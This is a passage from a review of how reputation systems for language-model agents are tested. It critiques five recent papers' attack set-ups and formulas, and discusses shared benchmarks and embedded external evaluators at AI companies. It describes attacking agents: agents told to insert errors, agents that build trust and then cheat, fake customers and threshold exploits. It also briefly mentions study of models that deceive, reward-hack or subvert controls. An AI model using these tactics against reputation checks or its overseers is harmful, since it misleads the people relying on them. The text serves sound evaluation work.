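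This check pooled 18 games and grouped the opponents by strength. A test of trust should group them by behaviour, such as how often they cheat, and it usually has only one kind of market to average over. The method is still worth copying, and an organiser can do so by calculating a separate ranking for each population and publishing a combined one only if the separate rankings agree within their margins of error.

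### A minimum reporting list

Anyone who publishes a comparison of agents should include at least:

- the number of games each entrant played, and the spread of its scores between games;
- the margin of error on each gap, with a tie wherever the test can't separate two entrants;
- how the organiser allocated expertise, seats and other luck, and whether every entrant faced the same draws;
- a separate score for each population, with the share of cheaters, the model behind each agent and the number of copies of the entrant;
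- the model versions, scaffolds, sampling settings and prompts, including those of any language model that acts as referee, and the dates of the runs;
- the number of games that crashed, timed out or ended in a refusal, and how the organiser scored them.

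## Checking the published tests of reputation systems for language-model agents

Since 2025 several research teams have proposed reputation systems for language-model agents, and each team reported a test in which its system did well. Readers can check a good deal without rerunning the tests, by comparing the attackers' behaviour with the behaviour the system is designed to detect and by working through the formulas. In five papers on such systems, the team that built the defence also designed the attackers, and the attackers differ greatly in how hard they are to stop.

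### Attackers that lose to a simple vote

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) gives each agent on a team a credibility score that starts at a default such as 0.5. The agents answer a question, exchange messages and revise their answers. A coordinator, also a language model, then receives each agent's score and writes the final answer. A separate judge model grades that answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. Over time, an agent's credibility rises if it contributes to good answers and falls if it contributes to bad ones.

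The main test used teams of five agents, three of which were told to insert subtle errors without giving themselves away. All five ran on small models (3 to 7 billion parameters) and answered maths, multiple-choice and research questions. Adding credibility scores to the coordinator usually improved accuracy. In one arrangement, it raised Llama 3.2's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 23% to 43%. In the worst case, Mistral on research questions, it lowered accuracy by 7 points.

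Majority voting beat credibility scoring on GSM8K, even though attackers outnumbered honest agents three to two. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that attackers sometimes switched to the right answer, in some cases because honest agents had persuaded them. The attackers also had no instruction to agree on a wrong answer. If they answer 12, 15 and 20 while both honest agents answer 18, 18 wins the vote. When a simple method like majority voting works despite an attack that should have defeated it, the attack was probably weak.

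On the multiple-choice questions, credibility scoring beat voting. Its accuracy stayed at about 31% whether the team had one attacker or four, while simpler methods never passed 24%. But guessing among four options gives 25%, so accuracy may have held steady only because it was already close to chance.

The results depended heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 as judge, Qwen2.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. On programming problems, GPT-4o mini approved many wrong programs even though it had a reference solution. The team of agents solved at most 16% of a sample of 50 problems, while a single agent working before any discussion solved 32%.

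The test supports credibility scoring for teams that have a reliable judge and face attackers that are easy to detect. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that their attackers were following instructions and that real ones may be harder to detect.

### Formulas that don't match the description

The printed rule for updating credibility is

new score = old score × (1 + rate × contribution × grade)

where the five agents' contributions add up to 1. In one of the paper's examples the team fails, so the grade is −1, and an agent with a contribution of 0 rises from 0.4841 to 0.4940. The printed rule would leave it unchanged. The examples fit a different rule:

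new score = old score × (1 + 0.1 × (contribution − 0.2) × grade)

Here 0.2 is the average contribution in a team of five, so an agent that had little to do with a failure sees its score rise. The rule also reacts slowly. An agent responsible for 0.4 of a failure loses 2% of its score, so one that had built its score up to 0.8 before turning on the team would fall back to 0.5 only after 24 such failures. The test did not include an attacker that built up its score first.

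*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes Dynamic Reputation Filtering, which selects a few agents from a larger group for each task. The selected agents propose solutions and grade one another's, and grades from agents with better reputations count for more. An agent's reputation rises if its grade reaches a pass mark and falls if it doesn't. The system chooses the next team by reputation and price, with a bonus for agents it has rarely tried.

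Below the pass mark, the printed formula is

loss of reputation = 0.1 × grade × current reputation

Lou and colleagues say that a lower grade reduces an agent's reputation more, but this formula does the opposite. With grades scaled from 0 to 1, an agent with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.025 for a grade of 0.5, only 0.005 for a grade of 0.1 and nothing for a grade of 0. The selection formula also adds an agent's price instead of subtracting it, so it would favour expensive agents. These may be misprints, because weak agents' reputations did fall in the test and the reported costs were lower for DRF than for its rivals.

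The reported costs are also oddly high. Lou and colleagues drew each agent's cost from a uniform distribution and scaled it to between 0 and 1. Unless the scaling was uneven, agents picked at random would cost about 0.5 on average, but the averages for all the systems are between 0.71 and 0.91.

The test used groups of 6, 12 and 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-R1. Instructions made about 30% of them highly capable, about 30% mostly wrong and the rest middling. "Malicious" agents had the same instructions as incompetent ones. With 18 agents, DRF solved 92.9% of programming problems, against 88.3% for DyLAN, the best of the other agent frameworks. On logic puzzles the figures were 70.5% and 66.2%. Lou and colleagues averaged several runs but don't report how much the results varied between them, and they didn't compare DRF with an older reputation system or with choosing agents at random.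 The results suggest that dropping agents told to give wrong answers helps, but not that DRF does this better than a beta score would.

As a useful check, the paper also tracked reputations separately over 30 programming tasks. Reputations rose for the agents instructed to be capable and fell for those instructed to be weak. The ART competition had no such check of reputation against assigned ability.

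A strategic cheater could also exploit the rule that exempts agents with a reputation above 0.9 from further reputation checks. An agent that starts at 0.5 and earns grades of 0.9 crosses that threshold in 18 tasks, so a patient attacker could have become exempt well before the 30-task run ended.

### A fraud that suits the detector

In *Ev-Trust*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulate a market in which requestors buy answers from providers and the two sides rate each other. An agent's trust in another combines its own experience with reports from agents it trusts. The system judges an answer mainly by how close the answer's meaning is to the question's. It also lowers trust when a provider's answers suddenly differ from its earlier ones. Providers consider the future income that trust would bring when they decide how to behave.

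The market started with 100 agents of seven types, running on GPT-5 Nano, and lasted 100 rounds. The three types of requestor were honest, gave good work bad ratings, or rated at random. The four types of provider were honest, honest at first and then fraudulent, lazy, or random in quality. New agents joined every round, and agents left after more than five rounds without business.

The fraudulent providers had instructions to ignore the question and write absurd fiction, for example about telepathic garden gnomes. In a sample deal, one of them answers a question about professional communication with a recipe for carbonara. Comparing meanings easily catches such answers. A real fraudster would more likely send a plausible answer with invented facts.

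The lazy providers are a better test because they stayed on topic while saying nothing useful. They took part in 14.2% of deals under Ev-Trust and only 10.1% under EigenTrust. The next table gives the combined share for all the bad types and the average number of rounds, out of 100, that honest agents stayed active. ICFP is a scheme that uses payments to encourage honest ratings.

| System | Deals with a bad requestor | Deals with a bad provider | Rounds survived, honest requestors | Rounds survived, honest providers |
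|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrust | 46.6% | 31.2% | 54.5 | 77.0 |
| Beta reputation system | 49.9% | 38.6% | 57.3 | 75.2 |
| ICFP | 23.4% | 46.1% | 99.3 | 58.1 |
| Ev-Trust | 13.5% | 34.2% | 97.2 | 95.8 |

Ev-Trust kept out bad requestors far better than the other systems, but EigenTrust did slightly better against bad providers. Part of Ev-Trust's advantage comes from the set-up, since the beta system and ICFP had no way for providers to rate requestors. A fairer comparison would let both requestors and providers use beta scores.

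The survival figures are the most useful part of the test because they show that Ev-Trust excluded cheaters without also driving out honest agents. Many studies report only how well a system excludes cheaters.

The choice of language model seems to have mattered little, since the agents completed 90.5% of tasks with GPT-4 and 89.8% with the much weaker Llama 3 8B. Their instructions determined most of their choices. For example, honest requestors were told to pick the most trusted provider. The test is therefore closer to Kerr and Cohen's scripted marketplace than to a market where agents decide for themselves whether to cheat.

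Wang and colleagues also prove that honesty is stable under certain conditions. In their sample deals, a provider receives $15, and good work costs it $5 while fraud costs $2, so fraud saves $3. If the provider values a future sale as much as a present one, honesty is more profitable when being trusted raises its chance of that sale by more than 3/15, or 20 percentage points. The proof assumes that the trust scores make this much difference. They might not if the fraud is convincing, and the experiment didn't include convincing fraud.

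### Separating better answers from better resistance

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a classification of seven attacks, based on a survey of attacks on reputation systems and on methods that programmers use to plant faults in software. In three, the attackers coordinate their wrong answers. In two, they behave honestly for 30 tasks and then cheat. In the remaining two, an attacker changes one arithmetic operation or one boundary value in an otherwise honest answer.

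MiniRep combines several agents' answers to the same question by a weighted vote. Before the vote, a small language model estimates whether each answer is correct, and a second program looks for signs of manipulation. MiniRep then adjusts the weight each agent has earned from past tasks, so a suspicious answer can't win on its agent's good record alone. It also limits the influence of agents that share a base model, so that three equally weighted copies count as 1.11 agents.

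The test had ten agents, three of them corrupted, on seven base models. Zhang and colleagues combined the seven attacks with four line-ups of agents and four choices of which agents to corrupt. This gave 112 conditions for each of three sets of 100 tasks: maths, programming and recognising emotions in text. All the methods received the same recorded answers, which is the kind of control the Alpha Testbed introduced. These are some of the results on maths:

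| Method | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 59.25% | 43.75% | 15.50 |
| EigenTrust | 56.00% | 42.01% | 13.99 |
| Beta reputation system | 55.25% | 54.37% | 0.88 |
| MiniRep | 66.75% | 61.95% | 4.80 |

MiniRep had the best score both with and without an attack. Its lead over the beta system was 11.5 points without an attack and 7.6 with one, so much of its advantage seems to come from checking answers before the vote, which also catches honest mistakes. The older reputation systems received the same estimates of correctness only after the vote, to update their scores. Giving the beta system these estimates before the vote would show how much the rest of MiniRep adds. Majority voting did badly this time, when many of the attackers gave the same wrong answers.

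The advantage was smaller on the other tasks. In programming, MiniRep scored 78.15% under attack and EigenTrust 77.92%. On the emotions task, MiniRep came first by one measure but third by another, behind the beta system and a simple running average of each agent's past quality. Zhang and colleagues also report that MiniRep beat every other method in 84 of the 112 maths conditions, but all 112 reuse the same 100 questions, so the results are not independent.

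This test is stronger than most for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues trained the detection programs on only five of the attacks, and MiniRep still led by 7 to 8 points on maths against the other two. In one attack, they also used MiniRep's current scores to choose which corrupted agents would cheat. This is closer to an adaptive adversary than anything in the tests of credibility scoring, DRF or Ev-Trust, though the attackers couldn't invent a new method after failing.

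The detector was weak. On maths, it flagged about 35% of malicious answers and 9% of the others. With three agents attacking and seven honest, that gives about 1.0 correct flag and 0.7 false ones per task. In programming, false flags would outnumber correct ones. A flag restricts an agent for at least three tasks, even if the agent is honest.

The detector can also flag at most three of the ten agents on grounds of suspicion, and every test has exactly three attackers. With five attackers it would miss at least two, however accurate it was. An operator of a real system wouldn't know the number of attackers in advance. MiniRep also requires information about which agents share a base model, and a dishonest operator might lie about that.

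### The price of an attack on real payment data

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates providers using public payment records instead of reviews. The payments are made through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services automatically. To rate an unfamiliar provider for a buyer, Anduin bases the score on other customers of the providers that the buyer already pays. Each of these customers adds to the score only to the extent that it spends money at both the new provider and the providers it shares with the buyer.

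Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker's score can never exceed what it spends at honest providers the buyer uses, however many identities it creates. Suppose ten genuine customers each add $5 to a rival's score, for a total of $50. An attacker can create thousands of fake customers and have them pay its own provider at no net cost, because the money comes back to it. But for the attacker to score more than $50, its fake customers must also spend more than $50 at those honest providers.

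A common alternative, *collaborative filtering*, counts the shared customers. Eleven fake customers could then overtake the ten real ones with 22 tiny payments, which would cost about 37 cents at the average fee of 1.7 cents per payment.

The data cover 157 days in 2026 and include 66.1 million payments worth $6.1 million. Ramji and colleagues computed ratings from 90 days of payments and checked whether the ratings predicted which new provider a buyer would pay next. They then calculated the cheapest way for a fake provider to reach first place in buyers' rankings, which is a harder test than a scripted attack. Anduin has three versions, which differ in how they divide a buyer's past spending among the other customers.

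| Method | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of first place with the largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | not given |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $1.86 |
| Anduin, maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $289 |
| Anduin, summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $289 |
| Anduin, amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $291 |

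The amplified version predicts about as well as collaborative filtering and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Both columns are needed, because counting customers looks very secure when judged by the cost of reaching first place but predicts poorly. It also lets a fake provider enter every buyer's top 25 for $310. The early testbeds didn't score prediction and the cost of an attack side by side.

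Ramji and colleagues' headline claim slightly overstates Anduin's performance. It combines a prediction rate of 23.6% with an attack cost of 20% of the buyers' total spending, but the two figures come from different ways of weighting payments. The version with the 20% attack cost predicted 22.8% of choices, slightly fewer than collaborative filtering did.

The 20% is also an average over buyers who spend very different amounts. The largest spent $12,612 in 90 days, and reaching the top of its list costs $291, or 2.3% of that spending. A fraudulent provider would profit if it could then collect more than $291 before the buyer noticed. The attacker's payments to honest providers also buy real services, so an attacker that could use those services would lose less than the table suggests.

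Anduin's main weakness is that it measures popularity rather than quality. If a buyer pays and receives nothing, the payment still counts in the provider's favour. The proof assumes that no honest customer has paid the attacker's provider and that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. A provider that delivers small orders for a month and then cheats on a large one breaks the first assumption, and possibly both. The results support Anduin as a defence against fake customers, but they don't show whether it can detect a real provider that cheats.

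The 813 buyers are also a small and unusual group. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day record, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days, and the 813 are those among them whose first new provider already had at least two buyers. The payment record doesn't show whether a language model chose the provider.

### Comparing the five tests

The five tests cover different parts of the problem:

| System | Attackers | Effect on honest agents | Separate test of the ratings | Data | Rerun in the other four papers |
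|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility scoring | Usually three of five agents, told to insert errors | Credibility tracked | Scores plotted over time | Simulated teams, benchmark questions | No |
| DRF | About 30% of agents, told to answer badly | Reputation tracked | Compared with assigned ability | Simulated teams, benchmark questions | No |
| Ev-Trust | Five scripted types | Survival and income measured | Trust compared across types | Simulated market | No |
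| MiniRep | Three of ten agents, seven attacks | Accuracy without attack and false flags measured | Detection rates, but not reputation alone | Recorded answers to benchmark questions | No |
| Anduin | Unlimited fake customers, cheapest attack calculated | Not measured | Prediction of the next provider paid | Real payments, calculated attacks | No |

Zhang and colleagues cite credibility scoring and DRF but didn't compare MiniRep with either. They compared it with voting rules, the running average, three older rating systems and Babylon, a reputation formula from a software project. Running credibility scoring and DRF on MiniRep's recorded answers as well would have given them a test that their designers hadn't set up.

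The tests of credibility scoring, DRF and MiniRep kept identities fixed, which is a more serious gap because re-entry under a new name defeated every system that Kerr and Cohen tried. Credibility scoring and DRF start newcomers at 0.5, which is probably better than the score of an agent caught cheating. MiniRep starts them lower, at 0.30 for quality, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether that is low enough to discourage re-entry.

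In Ev-Trust, new malicious agents joined throughout the run, which has much the same effect as old ones returning. In one set of runs, these newcomers lasted 10.4 rounds on average, compared with 45.2 for new honest agents. Since agents could stay for five rounds without any business, those 10.4 rounds may include only a few sales. Wang and colleagues don't report what the malicious newcomers earned, so a reader can't tell whether a fraudster who can open accounts for free would make a profit.

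Anduin handles re-entry best, because a new provider has no rating until it attracts suitable customers, and faking those customers costs money. Honest new providers face the same barrier. Ramji and colleagues acknowledge this but don't measure how much business these providers lose while waiting for a first rating.

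## Sharing a benchmark and having outsiders run it

A *common benchmark* is a test that many teams use in the same form, which makes their scores comparable. An *independent test* is one run by people who have not entered a system of their own. Each can exist without the other, though calls for better testing often treat them as one thing. A team that runs its own system on a common benchmark can still choose favourable settings, rerun the test until the result looks good, or take less care with its rivals' systems than with its own. An outsider who tests one company's agents with private methods has less reason to favour them, but nobody can compare the results with those for another company's agents.

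### Researchers as judges of their own work

Jelenc and colleagues observed that authors' own simulations tend to favour their proposals. They add that a complete test must include scenarios that break the model's assumptions. A model's author knows those assumptions well but has little reason to build such scenarios. Kerr and Cohen did so for their own Basic Trunits system and reported that cheaters could defeat it.

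In *Towards a Comprehensive Testbed to Evaluate the Robustness of Reputation Systems*, Irissappane, Jiang and Zhang make a similar complaint about systems that filter out unfair ratings. Most designers had tested these systems only in their own frameworks, against very few competing systems.

Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, counted the evaluation methods in 71 papers on trust from three AI conferences between 2002 and 2012. Over 80% relied on simulations, while the rest used real-world data for at least part of the evaluation. Yu also reports that researchers were still creating their own simulations, to get the conditions they had designed their models for. The count doesn't separate these from shared simulations such as ART, so it doesn't show how many authors judged their own work.

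Sometimes they had a good reason, because a new question may need a new simulation, at least until someone adds the question to a shared one. Yu's book presents three new methods and a simulated testbed for each. Two of the methods deal with popular providers that take on too much work and slow down, which most earlier research had assumed would not happen.

The disadvantage is that small differences between private simulations can change the results. In Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' test of unfair ratings, described earlier, TRAVOS scored 0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1 when 70% of the raters always lied. Irissappane and colleagues ran a very similar market with the same share of liars but 40 buyers instead of 20, and TRAVOS scored 0.16. The standard deviation across their 50 runs was only 0.09, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

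The length of a test also affects its result. In Irissappane and colleagues' market, TRAVOS needed about 80 of the 100 simulated days to gather enough evidence against the liars. It would have looked useless in a 50-day test and probably robust in a 1,000-day one. A common benchmark stops each author from choosing a different length, though it doesn't show which length is right.

### What happened to ART and its successors

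Yu gives no reason why ART's competitions ended after 2008, but other researchers recorded complaints about the testbed. According to Irissappane and colleagues, connecting a reputation system to ART was difficult, and ART could not support a system that stores its ratings centrally. Because the game's winner ignored other appraisers' reputation reports, they also doubted that the game could compare methods for handling false reports. Salehi-Abari and White objected that collusion was hard to model because each entrant controlled a single agent that competed with all the others. These complaints help explain why researchers built alternatives, but they don't establish why the competitions stopped.

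The alternatives attracted complaints of their own:

| Testbed | Setting | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| TREET | Marketplace | An early version had so many market settings that it was hard to tell whether a failure came from the market or the trust model (Salehi-Abari and White) |
| P2P-Sim | File-sharing network | The attackers use the trust model under test, so a worse model can face weaker attackers (Jelenc and colleagues) |
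| DART | Network of prisoner's dilemma players | The trust model's effect is hard to separate from that of the policies that act on it (Jelenc and colleagues) |
| Alpha Testbed | Abstract services, with one real agent | It can't measure what happens when every agent uses the same trust model (its own designers) |

In P2P-Sim, a weakness in a trust model can make its test easier. Attackers use the model being tested to find the least trusted sources, then download from them to spread corrupt files. EigenTrust can't distinguish bad sources from very bad ones, so attackers using it spread fewer corrupt files. An organiser can prevent this by giving attackers the same information whichever system is under test.

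The Alpha Testbed avoids this problem because it simulates every agent except the one being tested. For the same reason, it couldn't have tested Yu's methods for overloaded providers. A single buyer can always pick the best seller without doing harm, but a hundred buyers with the same trust model may all pick that seller on the same day and overload it.

There is little evidence that other researchers adopted these testbeds. ART's first two competitions each drew at least 16 entries, and Salehi-Abari and White report that researchers used DART to find weaknesses in well-known trust models. The Alpha Testbed's designers released their code and hoped that others would add trust models and scenarios until the collection resembled the public datasets that image-recognition researchers share. Their own review already covered six earlier testbeds. The five tests of reputation systems from 2025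 and 2026 described in the previous section all used other set-ups. This suggests that researchers built many testbeds but shared few of them, though it doesn't show how many groups used each one.

### A competition that lasted longer

The Trading Agent Competition (TAC) began in 2000 and was still adding games 12 years later. In *Competitive Benchmarking*, Ketter and Symeonidis (2012) count more than 350 entries and over 30 research teams that took part regularly. They helped run the competition, so theirs is an insiders' account.

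TAC followed a yearly cycle. Teams built or updated their agents, competed alongside a major conference and discussed the results there. The organisers then encouraged them to release their agents' code. With the released code, any team could run experiments against that year's best strategies, publish the findings and improve its own agent. Meanwhile, the organisers could make the simulation harder or more realistic for the next round.

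The organisers also replaced games. In the first game, agents assembled trips from flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets. After about five years, researchers understood this problem well and moved on. Later games covered a computer maker's supply chain, the design of a stock exchange, online advertising and an electricity market. When researchers found a design flaw in how the supply-chain game handled purchases, the organisers fixed it and kept the game.

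Until 2012, only teams with strong programming skills could take part, which discouraged economists and others whose knowledge would have been useful. Language models may lower this barrier, because an economist can now describe a strategy in words and have a model code it or play it.

Ketter and Symeonidis's account of TAC shows that one community could keep a shared test going by changing it. But TAC tested trading rather than trust, and they don't compare it with ART, so their account can't show that ART would have survived with a yearly update or published agents.

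The stock-exchange game could also serve as a model for testing reputation systems. Each entrant ran an exchange, set its market rules and tried to attract traders. In a similar reputation contest, each entrant would supply a reputation system, and the organisers would supply the buyers, honest sellers and cheats. Buyers could move to whichever market served them best.

### Objections to a single benchmark

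When Kerr and Cohen presented TREET, they acknowledged that ART had succeeded as a competition platform but argued that it was less suited to experiments on individual trust systems. An experimenter wants to change one thing and keep the rest constant. That is hard in a competition, where all the entrants act at once and an agent's success depends heavily on the others' strategies, as *Multiagent Competitions and Research* (2003) notes when comparing TAC with the robot-football contest RoboCup.

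*Performance Evaluation Methods for the Trading Agent Competition* (Borghetti and Sodomka, 2006) presents tools that control market conditions in the supply-chain game. With them, developers could test an agent under one condition at a time and find behaviour they might otherwise have missed. A competition's simulator can therefore also be used for experiments, but such tools can control only what the simulator contains. They would not have let an experimenter study the value-imbalance attack in ART, because all opinions there had the same price.

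Another objection is that a popular benchmark narrows research to one problem. Yu describes ART as designed mainly for models that cope with biased reports, which is only one of the problems trust researchers work on. Jelenc and colleagues responded by building the Alpha Testbed from replaceable parts, so a researcher can add a new scenario or measure without changing the rest.

The Alpha Testbed is flexible, but it doesn't support partial scores like those of the trust model Regret, which gives a seller separate scores for overcharging, late delivery and poor goods. The person who adapts a system to a common benchmark can also affect its score, as the choice of threshold did for TRAVOS. This is a reason to have the system's author adapt it and an outsider run the benchmark.

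Irissappane and colleagues propose testing on three kinds of data: full simulations, real ratings with artificial attacks added, and real ratings in which software has already flagged the fakes. They had implemented only the first two, using ratings from the film site IMDb for the second. The weakness of the third is that the software's guesses serve as the truth, so a reputation system would lose points for correctly trusting a rating flagged by mistake.

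Real data is also limited because, as Yu points out, the people in it can't react. A recorded cheat makes the same moves whatever defence the tester installs, so recorded data can't replace a simulation with live attackers.

Entrants will also tune their agents to a benchmark that never changes, as IAM's designers did, but somebody has to maintain a benchmark that changes. Maintenance is harder with language models, because a background population that runs on a hosted model stops working when the provider withdraws the model, while scripted agents last longer.

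These objections are strong against a single fixed game but weaker against a shared collection of scenarios that organisers revise every year. Such a collection does, however, need steady funding and people willing to maintain it.

### Independent evaluators at AI companies

Independent testing has advanced further at the large AI companies than in research on reputation. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported tests of early versions of its models by outside teams using their own methods. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release come too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

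In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation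 and reward hacking (gaming the measure that a model is trained or scored on).

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Within an agreed scope, for a limited time |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Right to explain limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depend on them | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |
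| Safeguards against conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the promise.

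The right to publish conclusions is less useful when the developer can withhold the evidence for them. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what it showed.

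They also have to trust METR's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

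Gyges wrote a month before the October announcement. The redaction notice has since shown that METR will tell readers when a company withholds evidence. The point about authority still stands, because a company can end an arrangement it entered voluntarily. Money seems a smaller problem for METR than for a typical academic group, since METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

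None of the work described in these announcements covers reputation among agents. The evaluators study one company's models and safeguards at a time, whereas a reputation test needs agents from several owners in the same market. The 2024 Concordia Contest came closer by testing cooperation with strangers, but it did not test the use of shared records about them.

A reputation test also doesn't need most of this access. An outsider can put a finished agent in a simulated market through its ordinary interface and observe whom it pays. Deeper access would help mainly with testing unreleased models or checking whether an agent had recognised the test. It is more important that others can repeat the procedure. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

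### Who holds, pays, publishes and retires

Someone with no entry and no stake in one should hold the hidden scenarios. Entrants can send their scaffolds to the organiser to run, so that no team sees the scenarios beforehand. Before entries close, the organiser can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the scenario files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Anyone can later use this code to check that the organiser didn't adjust the test after seeing the entries.

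Language models add a leak that ART didn't have. When an agent runs on a company's hosted model, the company's servers receive the text of the scenario. If that company has also entered an agent, the scenario is no longer secret from it after the first game. The organiser can ask the company to agree not to keep the text or train on it. A safer method is to run all the entrants on a hidden scenario in the same short period and then publish the scenario.

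The budget needs to cover upkeep as well as the first round. Suppose ten entrants each play 150 games against each of four populations, and each of these games costs $2 in model calls. A round then costs 10 × 150 × 4 × $2, or $12,000, plus the cost of writing new scenarios and reading logs. Entrants could pay equal fees in advance. If a single entrant covers most of the budget, the organiser will find it hard to publish a bad result about that entrant. A marketplace operator would be a suitable funder, since it needs to know which systems work, unless its own system is in the test.

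Everyone should agree on publication before the first game. The organiser might give entrants two weeks to point out errors and ask for redactions, but no right to withdraw once they have seen their scores. Under METR's terms, which are a good model, the report marks each redaction and states whether a conclusion depends on it. A simulated market contains few real secrets, so the organiser can usually publish complete logs once the scenarios are out of use. If an entrant keeps its scaffold private, the organiser should tell readers that outsiders cannot repeat its result.

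An organiser can sometimes repair a flawed test instead of retiring it, as in TAC's supply-chain game. The organiser should then give the test a new version number and rerun the earlier entries. Retiring a test makes sense when the best entrants are tied within the margin of error year after year, when the market it represents has changed, or when entrants have fitted their agents to the test.

To help detect that kind of fitting, the organiser can also run a simple program, unchanged since the test began, that always buys from the seller with the highest beta score. Suppose the best agent scores 0.90 on last year's published scenarios and 0.75 on this year's new ones. If the simple program scores 0.60 on both sets, the entrants have probably fitted their agents to the old scenarios. If its score falls from 0.60 to 0.45, greater difficulty could explain the whole gap. The check fails if the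 new scenarios are harder only for language models, for instance because the sellers write more persuasively, so the organiser should keep the style of the messages similar across the two sets.

Researchers who can't find an outside organiser can still exchange reputation systems. Each team runs the other's system in its own market, against its own attackers, and both publish the results whatever they are. Each system then faces at least one test that its developers did not design, although this doesn't create a common benchmark.
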